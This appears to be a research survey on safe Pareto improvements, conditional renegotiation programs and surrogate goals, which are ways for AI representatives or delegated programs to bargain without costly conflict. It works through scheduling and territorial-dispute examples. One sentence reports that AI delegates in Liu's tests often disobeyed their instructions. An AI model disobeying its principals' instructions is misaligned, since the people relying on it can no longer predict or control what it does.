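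The main argument for the assumption is that a renegotiation program behaves exactly like its default towards anyone it doesn't renegotiate with, so an opponent that treats the two differently is reacting to a feature that doesn't affect it. The player can also discourage such reactions by offering a fallback only to opponents that don't bargain harder against renegotiators. DiGiovanni argues that bargaining harder would then defeat its own purpose, because it would disqualify the opponent from the fallback. But this deters only opponents that want the fallback.

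A program can break the assumption by accident, as the accommodating program in the Scheduling Game does. That program chooses Slot 1 only if the other program is exactly "always Slot 1". A renegotiation program with that default has different text, so the accommodating program would choose Slot 2, and player 1 would get 0 instead of 3. Player 2 could avoid this by having its program look for the default inside a renegotiation program, but player 1 would have to be certain that player 2 had done so.

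Player 1 gains 1 from a matching proposal after a failure, and loses 3 if renegotiating makes it lose a concession. If it isn't certain what its opponent will do, it should renegotiate only if it thinks a matching proposal is more than three times as likely as losing a concession.

Opponents may also have a reason to deliberately ignore a program's details, an objection DiGiovanni credits to James Faville and Lukas Finnveden. A player whose program responds to the details of the other program may fear that someone will write a program to exploit it, as "always Slot 1" exploits the accommodating program. The player might therefore look only at basic facts, such as whether the other side renegotiates. A player who has decided not to renegotiate might then bargain more aggressively against everyone who does.

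A small reaction of this kind can outweigh the benefit of renegotiation. Suppose Aliceland plans to demand the desert and thinks there is a 10% chance that Bobbesia will demand it too. Without renegotiation, Aliceland expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose Aliceland offers to replace a war with mutual restraint, which is worth 1 to each country, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Bobbesia has made the same offer.

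| How Bobbesia behaves if it hasn't made the offer | Aliceland's expected payoff with the offer |
|---|---|
| Still demands 10% of the time | 1.70 |
| Demands 18% of the time | 1.50 |
| Demands 25% of the time | 1.33 |

Aliceland does better not to make the offer if doing so adds more than 8 percentage points to the chance that a Bobbesia that won't renegotiate will demand the desert.

People may well react to coarse facts like this, as the proposers in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment did when responders used delegates. That experiment tested delegation, not renegotiation, and a program that can read its opponent's full code has less need to guess. But the proof requires players to be certain that nobody will react this way, and it is hard to see how they could be.

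In a 2024 article, Macé and colleagues described the theory's assumptions about players' beliefs as "mild", along with a further assumption needed for a stronger result. In July 2026, the article's *Update for readers* changed this to "arguably strong". The new wording is fairer, because an opponent can break the no-punishment assumption without being spiteful or irrational.

### Reading the other side's program

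The model also assumes perfect credibility, meaning that everyone knows every program will do what it was written to do, for instance because the players can read each other's code. Macé and colleagues say the programs can also stand for a principal's instructions to a representative, or for the ways an AI could modify itself into a successor. But the other side must still be able to tell how those instructions would respond to its own. The AI delegates in Liu's tests often disobeyed their instructions, so reading the instructions would not have been enough to predict what the delegates did.

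Renegotiation also requires each side to verify what the other would have done against an opponent that doesn't renegotiate. Suppose B would have demanded only 50% from such an opponent, but demands 80% from A because A's fallback makes a clash less dangerous. Offering the fallback would then have led to a fight where there would otherwise have been a deal. In the model, A can rule this out by reading B's program and checking that it uses the same default in both cases. Outside the model, verifying this is as difficult as it is for Sauerberg and Oesterheld's default remapping.

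DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty. If a principal gives its AI a surrogate goal and delegates the bargaining to it completely, the other side might only have to verify the change of goal, not how the AI would have bargained under other circumstances. Whether this works is an open question. Even if it does, the principal would have to change what its representative cares about, whereas a renegotiation program can leave the representative's goals unchanged.

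### Who commits first, and what each side knows

The players must also submit their programs simultaneously and independently. If player 2 could see that player 1 had committed to "always Slot 1", it would choose Slot 1 too, and there would be nothing to renegotiate. Both players would then want to commit first. An early offer to renegotiate could also reveal private information, as DiGiovanni and colleagues note. For example, if a country publicly offers to replace war with a lottery, its rival may suspect that its army is weak.

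Players who choose at the same time may not choose independently. If two copies of the same AI choose programs, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. The theory applies only to players who think this evidence is negligible or who ignore it. Macé and colleagues give the example of causal decision theorists, who consider only what their choices cause.

The theory may not require players to commit simultaneously. In unpublished work, Macé and colleagues argue that players who commit in turn still have reason to renegotiate, but only under stronger assumptions about their beliefs and with opponents whose demands don't depend on whether the other side participates (a property called participation independence). DiGiovanni wrote in 2026 that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous commitment, but that this needs to be checked more precisely.

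Finally, the players must know each other's payoffs, or they can't tell which outcomes are improvements for everyone. Suppose player 2 prefers not meeting to Slot 3, but player 1 doesn't know this. Player 2 will not propose Slot 3, and player 1 won't know what to propose instead. If player 2 is actually happy with Slot 3, it might still pretend to dislike it, hoping player 1 will propose Slot 2. Dewatripont's firm and workers could fail to renegotiate for the same reason.

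DiGiovanni and colleagues think it should be possible to extend the theory to private information by using programs that disclose it only under certain conditions. For example, Player 2's program might reveal its true payoffs only to a program that won't use them to demand more. Macé and colleagues believe the extension is straightforward, but neither work includes it. So far, the proof that players would choose to renegotiate covers only disputes in which each side already knows how much the other would lose from a fight.

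## Which improvement to choose, and the payoff each party can secure, 2022 to 2026

A renegotiation program rescues a failed negotiation only if both sides have proposed exactly the same improvement. If they prefer different ones, they now have to bargain over which one to use. This can happen with any safe Pareto improvement (SPI), and Oesterheld and Conitzer call it the SPI selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each party secures a minimum payoff without the parties first agreeing on an improvement. Their argument for it has a flaw that looks repairable.

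### Peace on whose terms

The full Demand Game has only one useful SPI, which replaces war with a clash between unarmed leaders. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine giving each country one more unarmed action. It works like sending the leader, except that if both countries choose it, Aliceland annexes the desert peacefully. The parliaments can now replace war with either the clash or the annexation. Suppose the annexation is worth 2 to Aliceland and 0 to Bobbesia, and the commissions would otherwise go to war with probability 1/16, as in the randomised equilibrium.

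| What replaces war | Aliceland expects | Bobbesia expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A harmless clash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peaceful annexation by Aliceland | 1.06 | 0.94 |

Both countries gain from either change, but Aliceland prefers the annexation and Bobbesia prefers the harmless clash. If each parliament insists on its favourite, neither change happens and the risk of war remains. Each country then forgoes a gain of at least 0.19 because they disagree over a difference of 0.06.

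Sometimes a parliament can't tell which SPI it prefers. One might mostly improve on war, and another on the three peaceful outcomes. To compare them, the parliament needs to know how likely war is, but Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced SPIs for principals who don't know this.

They acknowledge the problem, but point out that a parliament can benefit from an SPI without solving it. The parliament can instruct its commission to accept any SPI the other side asks for, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In the example, a compliant Bobbesia would get 0.94, which is still better than 0.75.

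The weakness of this advice is that each parliament would rather the other followed it. A parliament that expects the other to comply will ask for the SPI that suits it best, and if both expect this, they will ask for different ones. If both comply, neither names an SPI for the other to accept. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that a symmetric SPI may be a natural choice in a symmetric game, but this doesn't help parties whose positions differ.

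### Accepting many outcomes instead of one

DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a method for when bargaining fails, called conditional set-valued renegotiation. The programs check each other and work out the default outcome as before. Each program then announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players as the default. The set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both sides picks an outcome from the overlap. If they don't, the default stands.

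In the Scheduling Game between two AI assistants, Slot 1 gives the first assistant a payoff of 3 and the second a payoff of 1, Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and Slot 3 gives each assistant 1. If the assistants can also agree on lotteries, a coin toss between Slots 1 and 2 gives each an expected payoff of 2.

If the assistants fail to agree, player 1 would like to end up with Slot 1. But player 1 doesn't know whether player 2 is *stubborn*, accepting only outcomes that give player 1 a payoff of at most 1, or *flexible*, accepting any improvement.

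| What player 1 accepts after a failure | Payoff against a stubborn player 2 | Payoff against a flexible player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Slot 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Only Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Anything that gives player 2 at most 1 | 1 | 3 |

A player who can propose only one outcome has to guess which opponent it faces. If player 1 proposes a set of outcomes instead, it does as well against each opponent as it would with the better of the two single proposals. The best outcome in the overlap is Slot 3 against the stubborn player 2 and Slot 1 against the flexible one.

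### Why the set depends on the opponent

A player can also lose a better deal by accepting a larger set of outcomes. Suppose player 1 is greedier and accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.5. It is considering accepting Slot 3 as well.

If player 2 insists on at least 1 for itself and allows player 1 at most 1, the sets overlap only if player 1 accepts Slot 3, which raises player 1's payoff from 0 to 1. But if player 2's only condition is that player 1 gets at most 1.5, accepting Slot 3 can lower player 1's payoff. Without Slot 3, the best outcome in the overlap is a coin toss between Slot 1 and no meeting, worth 1.5 to player 1 and 0.5 to player 2. If player 1 also accepts Slot 3, neither the coin toss nor Slot 3 is better for both players, so the rule might pick Slot 3, which gives player 1 only 1.

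The solution is to let player 1's program read player 2's program before announcing a set. Player 1's program can then add Slot 3 if the opponent would otherwise refuse to meet, and leave it out if the opponent would have accepted the better deal.

### Who chooses the rule

If the overlap contains several efficient outcomes, the players may disagree about the rule that picks one, because each would like a rule that favours them. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this disagreement isn't a new bargaining problem, because the players can reach the same results under any of the rules.

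For example, suppose both players accept a wide range of outcomes, and a rule that favours player 1 picks Slot 1. If the rule favoured player 2 instead, the players could still get Slot 1 by both accepting only that outcome, since a rule can only pick outcomes that both accept. A player who dislikes a rule can also compensate by accepting fewer outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues think players should therefore expect the same results under every rule and have no reason to refuse a proposed one. They compare choosing a rule to choosing a programming language, where everyone has to use the same one but nobody gains from using one rather than another.

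This argument proves that the same results remain possible, but the players may not consider them equally likely. A player who suspects that its opponent won't adjust to an unfavourable rule still has a reason to push for a favourable one. DiGiovanni and colleagues say only that it is reasonable to assume players don't think this way.

### The payoff from conceding everything

Player 1 can't get less than 1 in any efficient outcome of the Scheduling Game. Even if it concedes everything and meets at Slot 2, it gets 1. The same is true of player 2 at Slot 1. The list of these lowest payoffs, here 1 and 1, is the Pareto meet minimum (PMM). If *E* is the set of efficient outcomes, player *i*'s entry in the list is

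PMM*ᵢ* = the minimum of *uᵢ*(*a*) over all outcomes *a* in *E*.

The PMM doesn't have to be efficient. In the Scheduling Game, it is the payoff each player gets from Slot 3, and both players would do better with a coin toss between the other two slots.

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players will always be willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each player takes the outcome that its program would otherwise have reached and adds to its set what they call the Pareto meet projection of that outcome. This contains the outcomes that meet two conditions:

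- The other player gets exactly its PMM payoff, or what it would have got anyway if that is higher.
- The player making the offer gets at least its own PMM payoff, and at least what it would have got anyway.

The table shows the projections of two outcomes in the Scheduling Game.

| Outcome without the projections | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | In both projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 for player 2 and 1 to 3 for itself | 1 for player 1 and 1 to 3 for itself | 1, 1 |
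| 1.5, 0.5 | 1 for player 2 and 1.5 to 3 for itself | 1.5 for player 1 and 1 to 2.5 for itself | 1.5, 1 |

If the players would otherwise fail to meet, each player's projection includes that player's favourite slot, so each can still hope for it. In both rows, the two projections also share an outcome that gives each player at least its PMM payoff, so the players no longer have to propose the same improvement.

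### Why a player would make the offer

Theorem 3 in the paper covers the case where each player's program is optimal given that player's beliefs, but some player would get less than its PMM payoff. If every player adds its projection, each program is still optimal given the same beliefs, and every player gets at least its PMM payoff.

The proof takes player 1's point of view and considers each program that player 2 might have submitted. If player 2 accepts nothing in player 1's projection, adding the projection changes nothing. If player 2 accepts some of it and the sets didn't overlap before, the players now get an outcome from the projection instead of the default, and every outcome in the projection is at least as good for both as the default. If the players already had an agreement, the new outcomes are at least as good for both as that agreement, so player 1 loses nothing as long as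 adding them doesn't make the rule pick something worse for player 1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore require the rule to be transitive. If the overlap gains outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the one the rule would have picked without them, the new pick must be at least as good for everyone as the original.

The theorem also depends on what the players believe about each other. As before, they must be certain that nobody will punish renegotiation itself. They must also be certain that an opponent won't respond to the projection by removing outcomes from the set it would have accepted, and that any outcomes it adds will come from that same projection.

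DiGiovanni's intuition for this last belief is that an offer shouldn't give the opponent a perverse incentive if it is no better than what the opponent could get by conceding completely. In the Scheduling Game, player 1's projection of a failed meeting gives player 2 a payoff of only 1, which player 2 could have had by agreeing to Slot 1 at the start.

A more generous offer would be riskier for player 1. Suppose player 2 would have accepted Slot 1, but player 1 announces that it would also accept the coin toss, which is worth 2 to each player. Player 2 can then remove Slot 1 from its own set and hold out for the coin toss, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2 and lowers player 1's from 3 to 2.

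Even if the beliefs are right, the theorem shows only that a player loses nothing by adding its projection. The same reasoning would allow player 1 to add only its favourite outcome, Slot 1. If player 2 likewise added only Slot 2, the sets still wouldn't overlap and the players wouldn't meet. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by extending their tie-breaking preference so that players who expect the same payoff from two sets choose the larger one, and the guarantee depends on this extension.

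Rabin found the same minimum in *A Model of Pre-game Communication* (1994), which studies two players who talk before they play a game. If they talk for long enough and reach an equilibrium, each gets at least the payoff of its worst efficient Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni and colleagues note that this guarantee requires each player to know the other's strategy, apart from any randomisation. Without that knowledge, they can end up with less. Theorem 3 allows players to misjudge each other's programs, but it needs binding programs that can read each other, which Rabin's players don't have.

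In 2013, Yudkowsky described a procedure that also gives players their PMM payoffs if they all use it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that he didn't prove that each player would choose to use it.

### Why the minimum can't be raised

In the Scheduling Game, the PMM gives the players half of what they could get from a coin toss. They are not guaranteed to do better, because they could have beliefs that keep them at this minimum.

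Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 90% chance that player 2 is flexible and a 10% chance that player 2 is stubborn. If player 1 limits player 2 to a payoff of 1, its own expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If it raised the limit to 2, a flexible player 2 would accept anything between Slot 1 and the coin toss, and a rule that picked the middle of that range would give player 1 only 2.5. A stubborn player 2 would still allow player 1 only 1, so player 1's expected payoff would fall to 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.35.

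If player 2 holds the same beliefs with the roles reversed, each player limits the other to 1. They meet at Slot 3 and get 1 each, although each expected the other to accept almost anything.

Renegotiating repeatedly doesn't solve this. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who renegotiate over many rounds. Each round starts from the result of the last, and the players must make a strict improvement every time. A player may believe that its opponent will offer nearly everything in the final round if the player makes a small concession in each earlier one. Its best plan is then to concede as little as possible until the end. If both players think this way, every round makes them slightly better off, but their total gain can be almost nothing.

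DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in games where at most one player can get its best payoff, such beliefs exist for any number of rounds and any margin above the PMM, however small. A guarantee that holds for all the beliefs covered by the theorem therefore can't exceed the PMM. This doesn't mean that players will usually end up near the PMM, because those who expect their opponents to be tough but reasonable might offer more and do much better.

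### How the guarantee depends on what is possible

The PMM can be much less useful than in the Scheduling Game, because it depends on the worst efficient outcome for each player.

| Game | A player's worst efficient outcome | PMM | If bargaining fails completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | Meeting at the other player's favourite slot | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Demand Game with two armed actions | Letting the other country have the desert | 0, 0 | −3, −3 |
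| Demand Game with all four actions | Being unarmed against an armed country | −5, −5 | −3, −3 |

With only the armed actions, the guarantee raises each country's payoff after a clash from −3 to 0, but it doesn't necessarily bring peace. The game's four outcomes can average exactly 0 for each country only in a lottery that leads to war with probability 1/4. For example, a 3/4 chance of mutual restraint and a 1/4 chance of war gives each country 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. Someone would then have to make the countries fight if the lottery selected war. If both could instead refrain and each burn something worth 1, they would get the same payoffs without a war.

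With all four actions available, the theorem doesn't guarantee either country more than it would get from war. If Aliceland is armed and Bobbesia isn't, Aliceland gets 5 and Bobbesia gets −5. This outcome is efficient because Aliceland can't get more than 5 in any other. Each country's lowest efficient payoff is therefore −5, which is worse than war. When the countries project the outcome of a war, each offers the other only the −3 that the other would get from fighting, so the projections have no improvement in common. The countries can still agree to the harmless clash between leaders, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

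This result is strange because two actions that neither country would take have removed the guarantee. Neither would choose to be unarmed by default, and even a credible threat of war couldn't make it accept an invasion. If the countries first eliminated strictly dominated actions, as Oesterheld and Conitzer do, the PMM would return to 0 each. Rabin's version also gives 0 each, since it counts only equilibria. But DiGiovanni and colleagues define the PMM using every efficient outcome of the game, so their theorem doesn't automatically apply to this higher minimum.

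A single lopsided option can have the same effect on one player. Suppose player 1 in the Scheduling Game could skip the meeting and spend the day doing player 2's work, with payoffs of −10 for player 1 and 12 for player 2. This outcome would be efficient because it is player 2's best. Player 1's PMM payoff would fall from 1 to −10, while player 2's would stay at 1. After a failure to meet, player 2 would still be guaranteed 1, but player 1 would be guaranteed only the 0 it already had.

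The guarantee's value therefore depends on which concessions the parties consider possible. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements* gives the example of mutually assured destruction, which players would avoid if both preferred yielding to any demand over total annihilation. They may have this preference when the demands are ordinary, but if some possible demand is worse than annihilation, the guarantee no longer rules annihilation out.

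### A fallback that is offered too freely

The theorem requires players to be certain that opponents won't bargain harder because of the fallback. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with the objection that an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. This is because, in the published version of the method, a player makes its fallback available to any opponent that uses conditional set-valued renegotiation, however aggressively that opponent chooses its set.

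Suppose player 2 is deciding whether to accept the coin toss, worth 2 to each player, or hold out for Slot 2, and thinks there is a 60% chance that player 1 will give way.

| If player 1 doesn't give way | Player 2 expects from holding out | Player 2 expects from the coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| They don't meet | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 | 2 |
| They fall back on Slot 3 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 | 2 |

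Player 2 accepts the coin toss if there is no fallback but holds out if there is one. If player 1 was willing to accept the coin toss but not Slot 2, offering the fallback has reduced its payoff from 2 to 1.

Player 2 was going to accept a compromise because it feared getting nothing, and player 1's fallback removed that fear. The intuition about full concessions misses this case. The fallback never gives player 2 more than player 2 could get by conceding everything, but player 2 was not going to concede everything. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but a careful player could not be certain that its opponent would react as those assumptions require.

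To fix this, DiGiovanni proposes that player 1 add its projection only if player 2 doesn't respond to the offer by bargaining harder. A player 2 that held out because of the fallback would lose it, so it would expect 1.8 from holding out, as before, and would accept the coin toss. A player 2 that would have held out anyway could still use the fallback, since the offer hadn't changed its behaviour.

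*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements* describes a similar condition in its simpler example of two countries dividing a territory. Aliceland agrees to replace war with a better fallback only if Bobbesia bargains exactly as it would have without the replacement. Aliceland must also believe that if Bobbesia doesn't meet this condition, it will bargain as though Aliceland had never made the offer.

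In his 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni writes that the published algorithm should be reworked. He thinks a conditional offer looks like a straightforward way to avoid the problem, but he and his colleagues still need to confirm that this makes sense formally. The repaired program would also have to verify what its opponent would have accepted without the offer.

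## Whether the promise of an improvement changes what parties demand, 2021 to 2026

If an opponent bargains harder because a program has a fallback, the program can withdraw the fallback from that opponent. But a party may raise its demand much earlier, when it only expects an improvement to be available, and the higher demand then becomes its default. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is safe only relative to the default, which might have been different if nobody had known about the SPI.

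### A demand that rises from 50 to 60

Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide the desert's oil, which is worth 100. Aliceland can demand 50 or 60. Bobbesia is sure to accept a demand for 50 and has a 70% chance of accepting a demand for 60. If it refuses, the countries fight a war that leaves each with a payoff of 0. An SPI would replace the war with a milder conflict worth 30 to each country, and Bobbesia would still have a 70% chance of accepting a demand for 60.

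| Aliceland demands | If Bobbesia refuses | Aliceland expects | Bobbesia expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | War | 42 | 28 |
| 60 | Milder conflict | 51 | 37 |

Aliceland demands 50 if it expects a refusal to mean war, but 60 if it counts on the milder conflict. Aliceland gains 1 from the change, Bobbesia loses 13, and the chance of conflict rises from zero to 30%. Economists call this moral hazard, in which people take more risks when something protects them from the consequences.

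The SPI doesn't always have this effect. Aliceland would demand 60 with or without the SPI if it thought Bobbesia's chance of giving way was above 83%, and 50 in both cases if it thought the chance was below 67%. It would also still demand 50 if the milder conflict were worth only 25 to each country, because demanding 60 would then be worth 49.5 to Aliceland.

Suppose that before Aliceland sets its demand, Bobbesia has to announce whether it will take part. If Aliceland would have demanded 60 anyway, Bobbesia gains 9 by taking part. If Aliceland demands 60 only because of the SPI, Bobbesia loses 13. Bobbesia should therefore refuse if it puts the chance that the SPI caused the higher demand above 9/22, or about 41%.

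### Bandits who leave their weapons at home

In 2021, Vojtěch Kovařík, a researcher in game theory and AI safety, argued that this problem is hard to avoid. An SPI is certain to help if the representatives keep playing the same way. But the principals choose the representatives and their instructions, and they may choose differently once they know about the SPI. Kovařík's example is a merchant who sends a caravan through a forest where bandits live.

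The caravan's goods are worth 10, and each side needs food that costs 1. If armed bandits ambush the caravan and the guards give in, goods worth 2 get trampled and the sides split the rest, so each ends up with 3 after paying for food. If the guards resist, both sides suffer injuries, the goods are destroyed, and each side ends up with −2.

Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the guards respond as they would have to armed bandits. If the guards give in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4. If they resist, the caravan escapes with a payoff of 9 and the bandits lose only the cost of their food.

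| Payoffs of merchant, bandits | Bandits come armed | Bandits use the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Guards have orders to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Guards have orders to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

In each row, both sides do better with the SPI, but the merchant chooses the row. Without the SPI, the merchant orders the guards to give in, because 3 is better than −2. With it, the merchant orders them to resist, because 9 is better than 4, and the bandits end up with −1 instead of 3. Once the guards have those orders, refusing the SPI would leave the bandits even worse off, with −2.

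The outcome then depends on what else the two sides can do, and Kovařík considers several cases. If the bandits can become farmers and earn 1, they will, and the caravan will travel freely. But if they are rangers who take a share of the goods and keep the forest clear of monsters, the forest becomes impassable when they leave, and the merchant stays at home.

| Setting | Result | Merchant, bandits |
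|---|---|---|
| One encounter | The guards resist unarmed bandits | 9, −1 |
| The bandits can farm | They leave the forest | 9, 1 |
| The "bandits" are useful rangers who can farm | They leave and trade stops | 0, 1 |
| The bandits can visibly commit first | They stay armed and the guards give in | 3, 3 |
| The sides meet repeatedly | The bandits can threaten to rearm if the guards resist | 4, 4 is possible |

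In the ranger case, both sides get less than the 3 each that they could have had if the SPI had never existed. If the bandits can commit first, they turn down an SPI that could have given each side 4. Neither result contradicts Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, which compares two games played by the same representatives and does not cover which representatives the principals would send.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Kovařík also considers many merchants and bands of bandits who meet at random, with successful strategies spreading over time. Bandits who use the SPI do better than those who don't, so the SPI becomes common. Merchants who order resistance then do better than those who don't, so resistance becomes common too. Similarly, a company might come to favour more aggressive AI negotiators because they get better results, without deciding to take advantage of the SPI.

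Kovařík concludes that an SPI works fully as intended only if everyone acts, outside the dispute, as though SPIs did not exist. He imagines a fairy who appears after the principals have irrevocably sent off their representatives and offers a contract that replaces the worst outcomes with better ones. Everyone can safely sign if nobody suspected that she existed, but principals who expect her will give their representatives different instructions.

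### Keeping everything else the same

Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about this assumption, and that it is often more realistic than Kovařík suggests. If an agent changes its own goals immediately, the new goals guide all its later decisions. In an isolated dispute, there may also be little else to adjust. If the principals leave everything to their representatives, only the representatives have to behave as they would have without the SPI.

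Oesterheld gave the example of two people who send lawyers to settle a dispute. The clients sign a contract to pay the lawyers only in proportion to how well the lawyers do in the changed game. The lawyers may know that the clash they are trying to avoid is harmless, but it still costs them money. A client can beg a lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer has a financial reason to ignore this.

The client can still choose a more aggressive lawyer, which Schelling described as one way to gain an advantage through a representative. Oesterheld doubts that clients can easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is, and notes that many would use their regular lawyer. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise. The example therefore works best when the clients hired their lawyers before they knew about the SPI.

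Others replied that the merchant can make the SPI safe for the bandits by committing alone. But promising that the guards will treat an unarmed ambush exactly like an armed one isn't enough, because the merchant can keep that promise and still order them to resist both. If more than half of the bandits come unarmed, the merchant does better by always resisting than by always giving in.

The merchant must also promise to choose the guards' orders as if every ambush would be armed. The guards would then give in, and each side would get 4. Kovařík agreed that this would solve the problem but had no idea how a merchant could make such a promise, since a world where all bandits were armed might have developed very differently. He thought such a promise would be more realistic for advanced AI systems. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's default remapping has a similar difficulty, because it requires players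 to prove what they would otherwise have done.

Kovařík's other objections are less damaging. One is that a party might refuse a good SPI, hoping the other side will offer a better one next time. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already acknowledged that parties may disagree about which SPI to use. Oesterheld considers this a limitation of SPIs rather than an objection to them, much as a smallpox vaccine is still useful if it doesn't cure cancer.

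Kovařík also asks why people don't already use SPIs if they work. Perhaps they do, for example when a quarrel stops at shouting. Companies may avoid them because an agreement to compete less fiercely could break competition law. He roughly guesses a 75% chance that SPIs will turn out to be a new description of things people already do informally, with similar benefits and limits. Oesterheld finds it unclear what this would mean, and replies that it is easy to construct fairly plausible situations in which SPIs make a substantial difference.

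### Closing the gap in the justification

Even if demands don't change, the justification for SPIs still has the gap that Oesterheld found. An SPI is better than the default, but a principal may prefer some other instruction to the SPI.

In the Demand Game, the SPI that replaces war with a clash between unarmed leaders is worth 1 to each country if the commissions play the randomised equilibrium. Aliceland's parliament could instead publicly and irrevocably order its army into the desert before Bobbesia's commission chooses. If Bobbesia backs down with probability *b*, the order is worth 2*b* − 3(1 − *b*), or 5*b* − 3, to Aliceland. This is more than the SPI is worth if *b* is above 80%.

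A parliament that is 90% sure Bobbesia will back down expects a payoff of 1.5 from issuing the order. It can agree that the SPI is better than the default and still reject the SPI. If both parliaments think like this and issue their orders at the same time, they go to war.

In response, Oesterheld proposes separating the decisions, which he calls decision factorization. Each parliament first decides only whether its commission should play the unarmed game and fear a clash as much as a war. It leaves every other bargaining decision to the commission, including whether to make an irrevocable demand.

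The commission values a clash at −3, so it expects 0.75 from playing normally and 5*b* − 3 from an irrevocable demand. It therefore makes the demand if *b* is above 75%, the same threshold as in the armed game. If *b* is 90%, Aliceland's true expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. This is more than the 1.5 that the parliament expected from giving the order itself, so the parliament no longer has a reason to reject the SPI.

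The alternative is to find an improvement that works for any original strategy. DiGiovanni defines an SPI more generally as a transformation **f** that turns the programs **p** the parties would have used into new programs **f**(**p**). For every **p** in some set, all parties must do at least as well with **f**(**p**) as with **p**. If the set includes every program available to the parties, no default has a special status. Renegotiation programs are meant to achieve this by adding a fallback to whatever order a parliament prefers.

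This closes the gap, but demands can still rise. Suppose Aliceland's parliament thinks Bobbesia is only 50% likely to back down. Without a fallback, the order is worth −0.5, so the parliament won't give it. With a fallback that makes a clash worth 1, the order is worth 1.5, more than the 1 the parliament expects from leaving the choice to its commission. Adding the fallback to any given order is safe, but the parliament gives this order only because it expects the fallback.

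Separating the decisions avoids this, as long as the commission chooses after the parliament has changed its goal. The commission still values a clash at −3, so it won't make the demand when *b* is 50%.

### Why the surrogate goal may have to come first

The same reasoning applies to surrogate goals. In the dispute over oil, suppose Aliceland first gives an AI representative a surrogate goal that makes it value the milder conflict at 0, as if it were a war. The representative expects 42 from demanding 60, so it demands 50. If Aliceland's government instead sets the demand first, knowing that it will give the AI the surrogate goal later, the government values the conflict at 30 and demands 60.

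DiGiovanni explains the difference by what is at stake for the agent that sets the demands. An agent that sets them with the surrogate goal already in place would suffer from a clash, while one that sets them beforehand knows that a clash won't hurt it.

It may be hard to tell when a party has started to set its demands. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to have an AI manage their resources in 20 years. If knowing they will use a surrogate goal changes many of their decisions in the meantime, such as how they train their AI systems, the surrogate goal may no longer be safe for others. A developer that has already trained its AI to take more risks could be too late even if it adopts a surrogate goal before any negotiation begins.

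### Two conditions on demands

Higher demands can make an SPI unattractive to the other side, so a party that wants others to join needs to reassure them about its demands. DiGiovanni proposes two conditions for this.

**Participation independence.** A party's demands are the same as if the other side had not joined the SPI.

**Foreknowledge independence.** A party's demands are the same as if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not join.

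Formally, both conditions require that applying the SPI to a party's program doesn't change the program's demands. They also restrict which program the party chooses to begin with. Participation independence requires the party to choose the program it would have chosen if the others had used their original programs, without the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to choose the program it would have chosen if it had *believed* the others would do so. DiGiovanni describes these as working definitions that he may revise.

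A party can meet the first condition and violate the second. Suppose Aliceland must choose its demand before it knows whether Bobbesia will join, and thinks there is a 95% chance that it will. Demanding 60 is then worth 0.95 × 51 + 0.05 × 42 = 50.55, so Aliceland demands 60. It makes this demand whether or not Bobbesia joins, but it would have demanded 50 if it had known Bobbesia would not join.

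The table shows what Bobbesia gets under this policy and three others.

| Aliceland's policy | Participation independence | Foreknowledge independence | Bobbesia gets if it refuses | Bobbesia gets if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand 60 if Bobbesia joins and 50 otherwise | No | No | 50 | 37 |
| Demand 60 in both cases, because it expects Bobbesia to join | Yes | No | 28 | 37 |
| Demand 60 in both cases, as it would have without the SPI | Yes | Yes | 28 | 37 |
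| Demand 50 in both cases | Yes | Yes | 50 | 50 |

Under participation independence, Aliceland's demand doesn't depend on whether Bobbesia joins, so joining can't weaken Bobbesia's bargaining position. Bobbesia does better by refusing only under the first policy. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence holds automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and the programs keep the same demands when they renegotiate. This condition and the paper's assumptions about what players believe are enough to make each player willing to join.

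But participation independence doesn't protect Bobbesia from the second policy. Bobbesia joins because 37 is better than 28, but it would have got 50 if Aliceland had never expected it to join.

DiGiovanni writes that the precise argument for foreknowledge independence is unclear, though some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it limits the damage if other parties don't use the SPI. If Bobbesia can't use the SPI, perhaps because it can't check Aliceland's program, the second policy gives Aliceland 42 and Bobbesia 28, when they could have had 50 each. A developer that gives its AI an SPI could in this way make conflict more likely with every AI that doesn't use one.

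The example suggests another argument, which applies when the parties can commit in turn. Under the second policy, before Aliceland sets its demand, Bobbesia would like to announce irrevocably that it will never join. Aliceland would then demand 50, and Bobbesia would get 50 instead of 37. If Aliceland's demands met foreknowledge independence, Bobbesia would gain nothing from the announcement.

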